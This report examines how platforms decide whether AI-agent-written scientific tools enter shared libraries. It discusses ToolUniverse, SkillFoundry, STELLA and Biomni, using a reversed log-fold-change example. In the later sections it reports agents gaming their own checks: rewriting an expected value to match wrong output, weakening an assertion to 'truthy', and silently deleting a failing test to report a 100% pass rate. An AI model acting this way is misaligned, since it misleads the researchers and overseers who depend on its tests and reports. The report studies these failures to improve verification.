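# Acceptance testing of agent-made tools before they enter shared scientific libraries

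## From an agent's own script to a tool that others call

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It plans a step, runs a program and uses the result to plan the next step. Agents in biomedical research search databases, analyse sequencing data and predict how molecules behave. When no existing program fits the job, they write one, and sometimes train their own predictive model.

Most of these programs serve one analysis and nobody looks at them again, but some platforms keep them and offer them to other people and agents. *ToolUniverse* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such platform, which held more than 2,700 scientific tools by July 2026. STELLA is a biomedical agent that writes new tools as it works. Both raise the question of which programs others should be able to use.

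Platforms use acceptance tests to decide whether a program written by an agent enters a shared library, or registry, where other users and agents can find tools and call them. The term comes from ordinary software engineering, where a customer runs an acceptance test before taking delivery. Programmers also run many tests during development, but they use those to find out what to fix next. In this report, the program awaiting the decision is called a candidate tool, and the agent that wrote it is the builder. A candidate tool may be a single function, a workflow of several steps or a trained model.

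### What a tool looks like to an agent

A language model only reads and writes text, so it uses a tool by writing a short structured request with the tool's name and a value for each input. The software around the model runs the tool's code and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model therefore needs information about which tools exist and how to fill in the request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for offering tools to AI agents, sets the format of that information. Each tool has a unique name, a plain-language description, an input schema and an optional output schema. A schema lists fields and the type of each, such as number or text.

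The same form of call can run almost any kind of tool. Gao and colleagues explain that in ToolUniverse it can run a Python library, a machine-learning model, a dataset query or a laboratory instrument.

MCP requires a tool's structured results to fit its output schema and advises the client to check that they do, so software can easily catch a word where there should be a number. Everything else is in the tool's written description, including what the tool is for, what unit a number is in, and which group of samples is the baseline. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* that MCP has no built-in way to verify that this description matches the code.

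Agents also reuse skills, which are packages of instructions, often with code, for carrying out a procedure. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the subject, defines a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and a skill as a longer procedure that includes conditions for when to start and stop. It defines a plan as something that serves one task and is not kept. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) instead classifies the same Python function as a tool if an outsider supplied it and as a skill if the agent wrote it, tested it and keeps revising it. The distinction matters little when deciding what to admit to a shared library, because a stranger who relies on either one runs the same risk.

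### From one analysis to many callers

Suppose an agent receives a table from one experiment, with the untreated samples in the first three columns and the treated samples in the last three. It writes a short script that compares the two halves. The script contains no note about the layout and doesn't need one, because the agent has just looked at the file. If the output looks odd, the agent can read its own code and fix it, and any error it misses affects only that one analysis.

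In private reuse, the agent saves the script and runs it the next week on a second table. A language model does not remember earlier sessions unless some system stores them, so the agent now knows about the columns only if the code or a note describes them. Still, the agent can read the code, and the new table probably comes from the same laboratory in the same layout.

Then the script goes into a shared library unchanged. An agent in another group finds it by searching descriptions and calls it on a table with a different layout. This agent sees only the description, which is a sentence or two long, and not the code, so it has no reason to suspect that the script makes an assumption about the columns.

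These descriptions are often wrong. Shi and colleagues collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers (programs that each offer a set of tools) and used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They found a mismatch in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and at least one mismatched tool on 35% of the servers. Another 2,170 tools had no description. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts, but its code looked up currency exchange rates. The most common fault was a description that listed features the code did not have.

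The true rate is probably somewhat higher than the 11% that the model flagged. When people checked 200 of the tools that the model had passed, they found five mismatches. If that rate holds for everything the model passed, about 13% of the tools with a description have a mismatch. These figures are for general-purpose tools and don't measure the rate among biomedical tools or tools that agents wrote, though there is no obvious reason why either would be free of mismatches.

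Descriptions also leave things out. *From Docs to Descriptions*, a 2026 survey of 10,831 MCP servers, counted 3,449 cases of wrong parameter meanings and 3,093 of missing descriptions of what a tool returns. Missing return descriptions are a serious problem for scientific tools, because a number is close to useless without its unit, sign convention or baseline. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises makers to describe a tool as they would to a new colleague and to spell out the context they take for granted. This is good advice, but makers cannot apply it to assumptions they did not notice making.

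The practice of storing agents' code for reuse took shape in 2023. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that played Minecraft and wrote a program for each new task. The agent added the program to a library if a second instance of the language model GPT-4 judged that it had done the task. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents LATM, a system in which GPT-4 wrote a Python function from three worked examples and tested it on three more. When a test failed, GPT-4 corrected how the test called the function but did not change the function itself. A cheaper model then used the function.

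In both cases, the system that made the code also checked it. Maker and user were also closely linked, since LATM's cheaper model received the full function and could read it. Wang and colleagues shared Voyager's library a little more widely by giving it to another agent, AutoGPT, which then completed some tasks that it had failed on its own.

The field has grown quickly since. Of the 124 papers that Li surveyed, two date from 2023 and 103 from the first five months of 2026. Li regards the line between candidate and admitted tools as the most important boundary in such a library, because agents can now easily generate plausible candidates, which improve the library only if they are screened before admission. There is some evidence that screening matters. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points on average,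 while agents' self-generated skills lowered them by 1.3 points.

### A tool that runs and is wrong

The following case is hypothetical. An agent wants to know which genes respond to a drug. Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, so a laboratory can sequence the RNA from treated and untreated cells and count the copies to estimate how active each gene was. The usual summary for each gene is the log fold change:

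log₂ (activity in treated cells ÷ activity in untreated cells)

A positive value means the gene became more active under treatment, and a negative value means it became less active. The builder writes a tool for this comparison but puts the fraction upside down. Because log₂(b/a) = −log₂(a/b), every value keeps its size but changes sign, so the tool reports −1 instead of +1 for a gene whose activity doubled.

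The output shows little sign of this error. The tool runs to the end and returns one number per gene, as its schema requires, and the numbers lie in a plausible range. A standard two-sided test gives the same p-value whichever group comes first, so the list of genes that changed significantly is correct and only the direction of change is wrong.

In MCP, a malformed request produces a protocol error, and a tool that fails while running, for instance because an input is out of range, can mark its result as an error. The reversed comparison triggers neither, because its result is wrong but valid in form. This is a silent error. A biologist who knows that the drug switches on a certain gene might notice that the result shows the gene's expression falling, but an agent that calls the tool in the middle of a long workflow may never check the result.

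### What a test can decide

To catch the reversal, a test needs the right answer for at least one input. The source of that answer is called the test oracle. It may be a published result, a hand calculation, a second program, an expert's judgement or the builder's own expectation. If the builder works out the expected values with the same upside-down fraction, the tool will pass despite the error. A made-up table in which one gene doubles would expose the error, provided that whoever writes down the expected answer has the direction right. This is the reason to involve a verifier, a separate agent or person who produces evidence about the tool but did not build it.

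Tests sometimes accept a faulty tool (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). An early example of false rejection comes from Voyager, where a second GPT-4 instance checked the agent's work and sometimes failed to recognise spider string, which a player collects from a dead spider, as proof that the agent had beaten one. Anthropic warns of a more ordinary kind, in which an over-strict check rejects a correct answer because of its formatting or punctuation. A false rejection wastes the builder's work, but the builder learns of it and can try again. Nobody is notified of a false acceptance, and the faulty tool stays in the library for others to call.

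Acceptance checks that admit fewer bad tools tend to reject more good ones. Shi and colleagues showed this with 400 tools that people had labelled by hand, 197 with a mismatch between description and code and 203 without. When the prompt asked a language model whether description and code were consistent, the model missed 104 of the mismatched tools, more than half, and wrongly flagged 4 of the sound ones. When the prompt asked whether they were inconsistent, the same model missed none but wrongly flagged 53 of the sound tools, about a quarter. With both prompts, and a third to settle disagreements, it missed 5 mismatched tools and wrongly flagged 8 sound ones.

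What the test checks also matters. The easiest thing to check is whether the tool runs. A machine can do this without knowing any right answers, by watching for crashes and comparing the output with the schema, so the reversed comparison passes this kind of test.

Checking whether the tool matches its description is harder, because someone has to turn the description into expected answers. Li describes such tests as precise but narrow: a pass shows that the tool worked on those inputs, but the next caller's table may have different columns. The description may also be too vague to test. If the reversed tool's description is "log fold change of treated relative to untreated cells", one example with a known answer proves the tool wrong. If it is "compares gene activity between two conditions", the code does that, and the tool would pass any test based only on the description. A platform that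 cares about the direction of the comparison would first have to make the builder state it.

A tool can run and match its description but still use the wrong scientific method. Suppose the builder corrects the sign and writes an exact description, but the tool treats 3,000 cells from six patients as 3,000 independent observations. Cells from one patient resemble each other, so the results look more certain than they are and may include differences that would vanish with six other patients. The tool is therefore wrong for finding out what the drug does in patients generally, although it might serve to describe the cells in that one dataset. An acceptance test cannot fully settle whether the method is right, because that depends on what a later caller wants to know.

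## How scientific tool platforms admit generated tools

ToolUniverse has a written admission procedure, and no tool is supposed to get through it without review by a person. Contributors can write a tool themselves, connect one that runs on another server, or have an agent write it. Gao and colleagues call the system that does the writing Tool Discoverer. A user describes the wanted tool in ordinary language, and the system works through five steps:

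1. It searches GitHub, the Python package archive PyPI and ToolUniverse itself for similar code.
2. It writes a definition, with a name, a description, the inputs and a schema for the output.
3. It writes the implementation from a template.
4. It generates test cases, runs the code on them and scores the result.
5. It revises the tool and scores it again, until the score reaches a target or the rounds run out.

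The score is a weighted total of marks from 0 to 10 for functionality, reliability, maintainability, performance and test coverage. The target for tools meant for real use is at least 9. Maintainability, performance and test coverage describe how well the software is built, so a tool that computes log fold change with the ratio inverted could still get full marks on all three. Only the functionality mark should drop, and that requires a test oracle or a scoring model that detects the mistake in the code.

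The loop stops when a tool reaches the target score of 9, but it also outputs tools that never reach it, so someone else has to reject them.

### From generated tool to registered tool

Gao and colleagues put every candidate tool, generated or not, through a review before registration. The review begins with automated validation, in which software generates typical and edge-case inputs, records the tool's outputs and checks whether they fit the tool's declared function.

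At this stage, a component called Tool Optimizer also runs the tool on test inputs and rewrites its description to match what the tool did. It stops when the description scores about 8 out of 10, or after three rounds. This should remove many mismatches between description and code, but it can do so by changing a correct description to fit faulty code. If the optimizer detected the upside-down fraction, it might relabel the output as the change in untreated relative to treated cells. The description would then be true, and a careful caller could use the tool safely. But the tool would not do what the user asked for, and any test based on the new description would pass. A platform can guard against this by keeping the original request and testing the tool against it.

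Next comes a human reviewer. What the reviewer checks depends on the tool's provenance, meaning where it came from:

- **Authoritative data source.** If the tool fetches data from a body such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the reviewer checks that it returns the same records as the source. The openFDA tools took this route.
- **Peer-reviewed method.** The reviewer checks that the tool reproduces the published behaviour on reference inputs. The example is Boltz-2, a model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins.
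- **Tool maintained by its developers.** The ToolUniverse team evaluates the connection together with the developers, as it did with EvolutionaryScale for the protein model ESM Cambrian.
- **Everything else.** Scientific experts examine representative traces, which are records of inputs and outputs, and judge whether the results are correct, interpretable and consistent with what the field knows. ToolUniverse's own calculators for enzyme kinetics and statistical tests went this way.

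This is a reasonable way to ration expert time in a library of 2,700 tools. When an agency, a journal or a developer has already vouched for a tool, the reviewer only has to check that ToolUniverse connects to it properly. The safety of this approach depends on how reliable that endorsement is. For example, Gao and colleagues present Boltz-2 as a method already validated by peer review, but they cite a preprint for it.

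Generated tools could fall under more than one of these headings. If Tool Discoverer writes a new connection to openFDA, the reviewer can check the output of every query against the FDA's own records. The reviewer also has reference answers for a tool built on published code, the kind of material that a system called Paper2Agent converts into tools. A new calculation has no reference answers, so it goes to the experts, whose knowledge serves as the test oracle.

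A well-chosen trace can make an expert's review much easier. Gao and colleagues ran ToolUniverse's gene-activity comparison on public data from airway muscle cells of four donors, with and without the steroid dexamethasone. The tool found 4,028 genes whose activity changed, 2,211 up and 1,817 down. *CRISPLD2*, the gene that the original study had followed up, had a log fold change of 2.63. A tool that reversed the comparison would have reported −2.63 and swapped the two counts, and an expert who knew the original study would probably have noticed. The same expert would have had little basis for spotting the error in a made-up table of anonymous genes.

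After the review, the platform either registers the tool or returns it to the contributor or the automated loop for revision and another review. Gao and colleagues do not describe permanent rejection as an outcome, and they give no figures for how many tools pass the first review, are sent back, or are never resubmitted.

Gao and colleagues measured whether the ToolUniverse library helps agents. The coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, answered 56.7% of 60 questions about biomedical databases correctly without the library and 78.3% with it. OpenAI's agent Codex went from 81.1% to 92.8%. They present this as an evaluation of Tool Discoverer and two other modules, but the experiment compares agents with and without the whole library, so it can't show what share of generated tools are correct or whether the agents used any.

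### What the public code and guides require

The Zitnik Lab at Harvard, which develops ToolUniverse, publishes the code for Tool Discoverer. A February 2026 copy, *Source code for tooluniverse.compose_scripts.tool_discover*, has a target of 8.5 and a limit of two rounds by default. This copy is older than the July 2026 version of the paper, so the current code may be stricter.

In this copy, a single call to a language model produces the code, the definition and the test cases together. Each test case is an input with no expected output. The program runs the tool on every input and counts a pass if the result contains no error message:

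score = 10 × (tests without an error message ÷ all tests)

The upside-down comparison would score 10 out of 10. The scoring also has a small flaw: a call that crashes outright counts as a pass, because the test record has no error field where the scoring code checks for one. This probably matters little in practice, since ToolUniverse normally turns crashes into error messages first.

A second model can then replace the test score with its own, so a tool that failed half its tests could in principle still reach the target. The model receives the first 2,000 characters of the code, the first 200 of the description, up to two test inputs and the number of tests passed, but none of the tool's outputs. It could therefore catch a reversed fraction from the code, but not from a strange result.

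When the loop ends, the program saves the tool's files whatever the final score. That is fine as long as a person looks at the tool before anyone else uses it, but makers can also use and share tools outside the main library. According to *Adding Custom Tools to ToolUniverse*, instructions from the project's GitHub account, mims-harvard, ToolUniverse automatically loads any tool in a user's workspace folder. Makers can also package their tools as plugins for others to install. Gao and colleagues describe expert review for tools entering ToolUniverse itself, but it is unclear whether anyone reviews the plugins.

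The lab's contributor guides are less demanding than the paper. Zitnik Lab's *Contributing to ToolUniverse* lists automated checks of tests, code style and data types; a maintainer review of code quality and design; a documentation review; and a check that the tool works as expected. It doesn't mention the four provenance routes or scientific experts who read traces. The lab does ask for tests that cover more than 90% of the code, but coverage measures how many lines run during testing, and a test can run every line without checking the result. One sample test in the guide gives a tool a canned database response and checks only that the tool returns something.

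Zitnik Lab's *Contributing Local Tools to ToolUniverse* has a better sample test. It gives a text tool the word "hello" and requires "HELLO" in return, so the tool's output is compared with a known correct answer. However, the guide's overview marks such tests as optional, while a later section requires over 90% coverage. The guide also tells contributors to edit a certain file in four places and, a little later, not to edit it at all. Parts of the guide are probably just out of date, and the maintainers may well do more than it requires. Still, a contributor who had read only the guides would not know that a scientist is supposed to examine the tool's results.

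### What format checks catch

The strictest automated requirement is in mims-harvard's *ToolUniverse Tool Creator*, a skill that agents use to make new tools for ToolUniverse. Every new tool must pass a script that runs it on its example inputs and compares the response with the tool's output schema, if it has one. The script skips tools that need an access key it does not have.

The project lists seven mistakes that it blames for 90% of failures. The most common, which it says affects 60% of new tools, occurs when a tool accepts either an ID or a name but its maker forgets to allow an empty value in the unused field. The software then rejects valid requests. Tool names longer than 55 characters break MCP compatibility. A missing line in a configuration file keeps a tool from loading, with no error message. The project doesn't explain where the percentages come from, so they are best read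 as rough estimates from experience. A library with hundreds of contributed tools still needs automated checks for such mistakes, because human reviewers would not catch them reliably.

The seven mistakes concern loading, formats, error handling and the testing itself, and none is a wrong scientific result. This may partly reflect how the project looks for mistakes, since a script that never compares results with known answers cannot detect wrong ones.

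Makers can also satisfy a format check without improving the tool. When a response does not match its schema, the skill advises fixing the response or updating the schema. Updating the schema is often right, but an agent trying only to pass the check may do it when the response is wrong. The skill also sensibly recommends a test against the live database, but in the sample code that test prints a warning and passes when the database returns an error.

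### SkillFoundry's repair-or-remove loop

At Carnegie Mellon University, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFOUNDRY*, built a system that removes candidates if it cannot get them to pass. SkillFoundry searches code repositories, databases, notebooks and papers for scientific procedures and turns them into skills. Each skill comes with a contract that sets out its task, inputs, outputs, software requirements and steps. The system then applies up to three kinds of test:

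- An execution test runs the skill as the contract prescribes and checks that it works.
- A system test covers skills that need special infrastructure, such as a computing cluster.
- A synthetic-data test feeds the skill controlled, made-up inputs. It checks that the skill accepts every argument in its contract and returns the same output each time.

The synthetic-data test helps catch silent errors that arise when a skill's results depend on a leftover file or setting that the next user won't have. It helps less with a wrong formula, which gives the same wrong answer on every run.

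If a skill fails in SkillFoundry, a language model diagnoses the failure, repairs either the skill or the test, and runs the test again. This repeats until the skill passes or the system drops it. Sometimes the test is at fault, but a model that can edit both could also weaken the test to let a faulty skill pass. SkillFoundry partly separates building from testing by having GPT-5.4 write the skills and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini test them. However, GPT-5.4-mini also makes the repairs, so it tests its own repairs.

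The system then compares how well an agent does on sample tasks with and without the skill, and revises skills that bring no clear benefit. It also looks for similar skills in its own library and in public ones, and discards or merges duplicates.

At the time of the paper, the library held 286 skills drawn from 394 resources. All the skills pass the required tests, because the procedure works on each one until it passes and otherwise removes it. The perfect pass rate therefore doesn't show how demanding the tests are. Shen and colleagues don't report how many candidates the system removed, how many it repaired, or in how many of those repairs it changed the test, all of which would help show this.

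### Why running is a weak signal

Shen and colleagues also tried the library on MoSciBench, a benchmark of research questions on six scientific datasets, from population genetics to cyclones. The same coding agent answered the questions with and without the skills. The benchmark has two scoring rules, one in its software and one in its paper.

| Average over six datasets | Without skills | With skills |
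|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, software's rule | 61.19% | 66.73% |
| Accuracy, paper's rule | 43.85% | 53.05% |
| Code ran successfully | 100% | 100% |

The skills seem to have helped, but the absolute gain is small. The published percentages are consistent with datasets of 13 to 17 questions each, or 88 in total. If those sizes are right, the agent gained about five correct answers under the first rule and eight under the second.

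The bottom row matters more for admission. The agent's code always ran, yet a third of the answers were wrong even with the skills and the more generous rule. Without the skills and by the stricter rule, more than half were wrong. Someone who knew only that the code had run would have learned nothing about which answers to trust. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds of being right after a pass = odds before × (chance that a right tool passes ÷ chance that a wrong tool passes)

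If right and wrong tools pass a test equally often, the ratio of their pass rates is 1, and passing doesn't change the odds that a tool is right. On MoSciBench, the code ran whether its answer was right or wrong, so the ratio for that check was exactly 1.

This is roughly what we should expect from agents that write code in a loop. The agent can read the error message after a crash and fix the cause, but a silent error gives it nothing to act on. With more rounds of repair, fewer candidate tools will still crash, whether or not their results are right. An execution check was probably more informative when people wrote scientific code in a hurry, because a crash suggested carelessness elsewhere in the code.

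MoSciBench grades answers to research questions, however, so it does not give an error rate for tools. An agent can write correct code and still reach a wrong answer through poor reasoning.

Another experiment by Shen and colleagues comes closer to showing a faulty workflow. They asked Biomni, a biomedical agent from Stanford, to find the cells involved in height using scDRS, a statistical method that combines genetic associations with single-cell RNA data. Biomni did the analysis three times on its own and three times with a skill that SkillFoundry had written for the task. On its own, it often left out the option that filters the data, so scDRS silently scored noisy genes that it should have ignored.

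The experimenters could see this because they had an expert's scores for the same cells. The root-mean-square error was 0.11 without the skill and 0.02 with it. Two of the three runs with the skill matched the expert exactly, but one of those two met only three of the seven criteria for a complete analysis. Three runs on each side are too few to measure the effect reliably, but they provide a biomedical example, and no execution check would have caught the missing filter.

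Shen and colleagues call internal validation a screening step, not final evidence that a skill is useful, and they advise caution in using the library where reliability matters.

### STELLA and Biomni

*STELLA* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent plans, a second runs the analysis, a third criticises the results and a fourth creates tools. New tools go into a growing collection called the Tool Ocean. The paper says the tool-creating agent can "identify, test, and integrate" them, but does not explain what the tests are, what a tool must do to pass, or whether anyone can reject a tool.

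In their main example, STELLA studies how tumours become resistant to chemotherapy, and the critic finds the first analysis too descriptive. The tool-creating agent then builds a model that predicts the effects of disturbing individual genes, and STELLA uses it to name *MTF1* as the key regulator of resistance. The new tool's first output thus goes straight into a scientific conclusion. The critic might object to an implausible gene, but Jin and colleagues do not describe it examining the tool.

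A newer paper by Jin, Xu and colleagues, also called *STELLA*, adds a benchmark for tool creation, with 47 tasks from ten biomedical fields and expert-validated reference answers. STELLA completed every task and scored 4.01 out of 5, ahead of Biomni at 3.33. The scores cover the technical accuracy, domain knowledge, reasoning, tool innovation and clarity of an agent's answers. They suggest that STELLA often makes tools that work, but they don't measure whether it keeps bad ones out of the Tool Ocean. Completion was again a poor guide to quality, since OpenAI's GPT-4o completed every task but had the lowest score, 2.60, while the same company's o3 completed only 70.2% and scored 3.08.

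People chose the tools for *Biomni* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) after an agent had read 2,500 recent papers, 100 from each of 25 fields, and listed the tasks, tools and databases that the research required. Human experts then verified the tools with test cases. The resulting library had 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Huang and colleagues left it to future work to let Biomni find and add tools by itself. This division of labour is attractive because an agent can read far more papers than any committee, and an expert who receives a bad suggestion loses only the time it takes to reject it.

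Biomni's library seems to have stayed about that size. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* lists more than 150 tools, 59 databases and more than 100 software packages. ToolUniverse has about 18 times as many tools, and it is far from clear that experts could test them all as carefully. However, Stanford University (2026) announced in July that Biomni had appeared in the journal *Science* and that more than 10,000 labs were using a prototype, so a single faulty tool accepted into Biomni could now reach thousands of labs.

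### Missing rejection rates

None of the four projects appears to have published a rejection rate. A rejection rate alone would not show how good the checks are, since a platform can reject many sound tools and still admit bad ones. Someone would also have to independently check samples of the admitted and rejected tools to estimate the rates of false acceptance and false rejection. No such figures exist for these platforms either.

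| Platform | Who tests | What they test | Who decides | Published rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUniverse | Automated checkers, then human reviewers | Fit between behaviour and description; then source records, published behaviour, connection to the developer's tool, or input-output traces | The platform, after mandatory human review | None |
| SkillFoundry | A language model other than the one that wrote the skill | Whether the skill runs, gives stable output on made-up data, helps an agent and is new | The automated pipeline | None; no count of removed or repaired skills |
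| STELLA | The agent that creates the tools | Not stated | Not stated; apparently the agent | None |
| Biomni (initial library) | Human experts | Selected tools, with test cases | Human experts | None; only the 150 tools kept |

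## Tests written by the agent that built the tool

An agent that builds a tool usually tests it before anyone else does. It writes code to meet the request, then writes some tests and runs them. When a test fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and runs the tests again. Once they all pass, it submits the tool. ToolUniverse's scoring loop is a more elaborate version of this process.

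Agents do write better code when they can run and revise it. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave six models the same engineering problems, first asking for a single answer and then letting them run and revise their code. In the simpler of the two agent set-ups, all six models improved, and the average share of correct programs rose from 59.0% to 69.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest of the six, rose from 32.9% to 65.9%.

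A platform that admits a tool because the builder's tests pass is using development tests as an acceptance test. The builder revised the code until it passed those tests, so any tool the builder finished would pass them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an audit of the evidence on automatic bug fixes, likewise states that a test is no longer unseen validation once a model has used it to revise its code.

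A faulty tool can pass its builder's tests for three reasons, and any of them could hide the reversed sign in the log fold change. The builder may put the same mistake into its expected answers. It may test only the format of the output, not the sign. Or it may correctly write a test that expects +1 for a gene whose activity doubled, see it fail, and change the expected value to −1. Nobody appears to have measured how often each happens with biomedical tools, so the figures below come mostly from engineering calculations and general software.

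### Writing code and writing tests are different skills

Hamdi and colleagues study finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends, stretches or vibrates. The method divides the structure into small elements and solves approximate equations for all of them together. Silent errors are a serious risk, as they are in biomedical analysis.

The researchers prepared 17 tasks, such as calculating how a thin plate bends or how a metal hardens under load. Fifteen models attempted each task five times in two separate exercises. They gave one answer per attempt and could not run anything. In one exercise, the model wrote a program from a detailed specification, and it counted as correct if its outputs matched those of a reference program on a fixed set of inputs. In the other, the model wrote tests. A test counted as good only if it accepted the reference program and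 rejected the faulty programs the researchers had prepared for it.

| Model | Correct programs | Good tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78.8% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.2% | 42.8% |
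| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 44.4% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9% | 36.5% |

A platform can infer fairly little about the quality of an agent's tests from how well it codes. Across the 15 models, scores for writing programs and writing tests were somewhat correlated (about 0.46), but Claude Fable 5.1 came first at programs and eighth at tests, while GPT-5.6 Luna came eleventh at programs and third at tests.

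The gap between the quality of an agent's programs and the quality of its tests can be extreme on a single task. Fable wrote a correct program in all ten attempts at the two easier versions of a plate-bending task, but none of its tests for them were good. On a task about the shape functions of a triangular element, all of GPT-6 Astra's programs were wrong and all its tests were good.

The two columns measure different things, so a model with 80% in both is not equally good at both. The test scores may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers told the models what each test should check, which an agent testing its own tool has to work out for itself. But an agent that can run its tests would probably notice some of the bad ones.

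### Why 249 wrong programs got through

The agent experiments come closer to what a platform would receive. Across both set-ups, the six models made 1,020 attempts and handed in 926 programs, of which 249 (27%) were wrong. The simpler set-up, SimpleAgent, accepted a program only if the last code the agent had run finished without an error. Of the 501 programs that met this condition, 146 were wrong.

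To find out why the agents' own checks had missed the errors, Hamdi and colleagues had three language models read the full record of each wrong attempt and label what was wrong with the testing. An attempt could get several labels. The three models gave identical labels to 104 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra chose the final labels for the other 145.

| Failure | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
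| Inadequate coverage: the tests omit relevant shapes, loads, outputs or variables | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a 3D vibration program only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program failed on a distorted mesh. |
| Generic consistency checks: the agent takes general properties as proof that the numbers are right | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 checked such things as the symmetry of a matrix and the response to rigid movement. Its program also failed on a distorted mesh. |
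| Non-independent verification: code and expected results share an error or an unchecked assumption | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the misreading in both. Its tests passed, but the program failed four of five outside checks. |
| Test accommodation: the agent changes the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output. The program failed three of five outside checks. |
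| Unverified change: the agent edits the code after testing and does not test it again | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed how its program updated permanent deformation. The running total, which can only grow, came out negative. |
| Ineffective assertions: the test is too permissive to catch a real error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected displacement, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

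Missing behaviour was by far the most common problem. At least one of the two most frequent labels applied to 220 of the 249 attempts. The biomedical counterpart of the cube is a tidy table with equal groups, no missing values and the columns in the expected order. A generic check might be that the log fold change switches sign when the two groups are swapped. That is a sensible property to test, but a tool that had the fraction upside down would also pass.

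A shared error is less common but harder for the builder to catch, because further tests based on the same misreading will also pass. Strong models made such errors too, and 7 of the 19 wrong programs from Claude Opus 5 were labeled as shared errors.

These shares cover only wrong programs. Agents that submitted correct ones may have tested just as narrowly and been lucky, but nobody labelled those attempts. The figures therefore show what the tests lacked, but not how much a platform's decisions would have improved with better tests. Hamdi and colleagues responded by trying a separate tester, which the next section covers with the other evidence on verifiers.

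### What builders leave out, and when they write the tests

Agents also write narrow tests for ordinary software. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two Microsoft Copilot agents to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, and held back 222 tests of its behaviour. In six runs without access to those tests, the agents wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code in isolation, and declared the work complete with 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours missing. Most of the missing behaviours appear only when somebody uses the table in a browser. One agent considered a browser test but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

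Agents also add mocks to tests more often than other programmers do. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database, that returns a canned response. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, against 26% of those by others. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, so a platform may well want some. But a tool that has only run against a mock database may fail on what the real one returns.

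Requiring agents to write more tests is unlikely to help. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of the tests showed the agent what the program did but didn't compare it with an expected result. Telling agents to write more or fewer tests did not significantly change the outcome.

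Agents usually write their tests late. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 5,439 code changes that included tests. In 52.0% of them, the agent wrote all the surviving tests after the last code edit that the task needed, and in another 31.3% it wrote them in the same step as that edit. Only 16.7% had any test written before it. An agent that writes tests after finishing the code can run the code and copy the output into the test as the expected answer. Writing tests first would prevent this copying, but the same model could still misread the request in the same way for both the tests and the code.

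### Weakened and deleted tests

The clearest documented cases come from a system that repaired tests for a business web application. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, analysed 300 of its reports, which covered ten groups of test scenarios. Seven groups ended with all their remaining tests passing. In one of the seven, the agent replaced a check that a value equals 5 with a check that it is "truthy", which almost any value other than zero or nothing would pass. In another, after repeated failures, it silently deleted the failing test, and the final report showed a 100% pass rate. Counting these two groups as failures lowers the success rate from 70% to 50%.

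A truthy check on the inverted log fold change would accept −1 as readily as +1. But Lee's rate probably doesn't apply to tool builders, because the system in that study was assigned to repair test scripts, not the application, and so could only change the tests. A builder can also fix the code. Lee also classified only ten groups, all from one application, and did so alone.

Larger samples of agents that can edit both code and tests suggest that they rarely delete tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 472 performance fixes in which agents had changed test files, and only 3 of the fixes removed tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) screened 504 steps of work by four coding agents. The agents had removed 101 lines of assertions from existing test files, but they never added a marker to skip a test, and their versions of the tests never passed when the original tests failed. Some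 of the removals may have been reasonable, because tests have to change when the required behaviour does.

Weakened tests are harder to count than deleted ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared code contributions by agents and by people, and concluded that its data do not show whether agents weaken the tests they modify more often than developers do. Agents added assertions to the tests they modified slightly more often than developers did (23.5% of modified tests against 19.6%).

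In the finite-element study, test accommodation affected 30 of the 926 programs that agents handed in, counting only those that turned out wrong. Kimi K3 accounted for 10 of the 30 cases, DeepSeek V4 Flash for 9, Claude Opus 5 for one, and GPT-5.6 Sol for none.

Changed tests therefore look like the least common of the three problems, and they are the easiest for a platform to deal with. The platform can keep every version of the tests and send any deleted test or altered expected value to a reviewer, much as Lee recommends. It can also rerun the whole suite on the exact version it is about to admit, which would catch many of the untested late edits.

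### What a pass is worth

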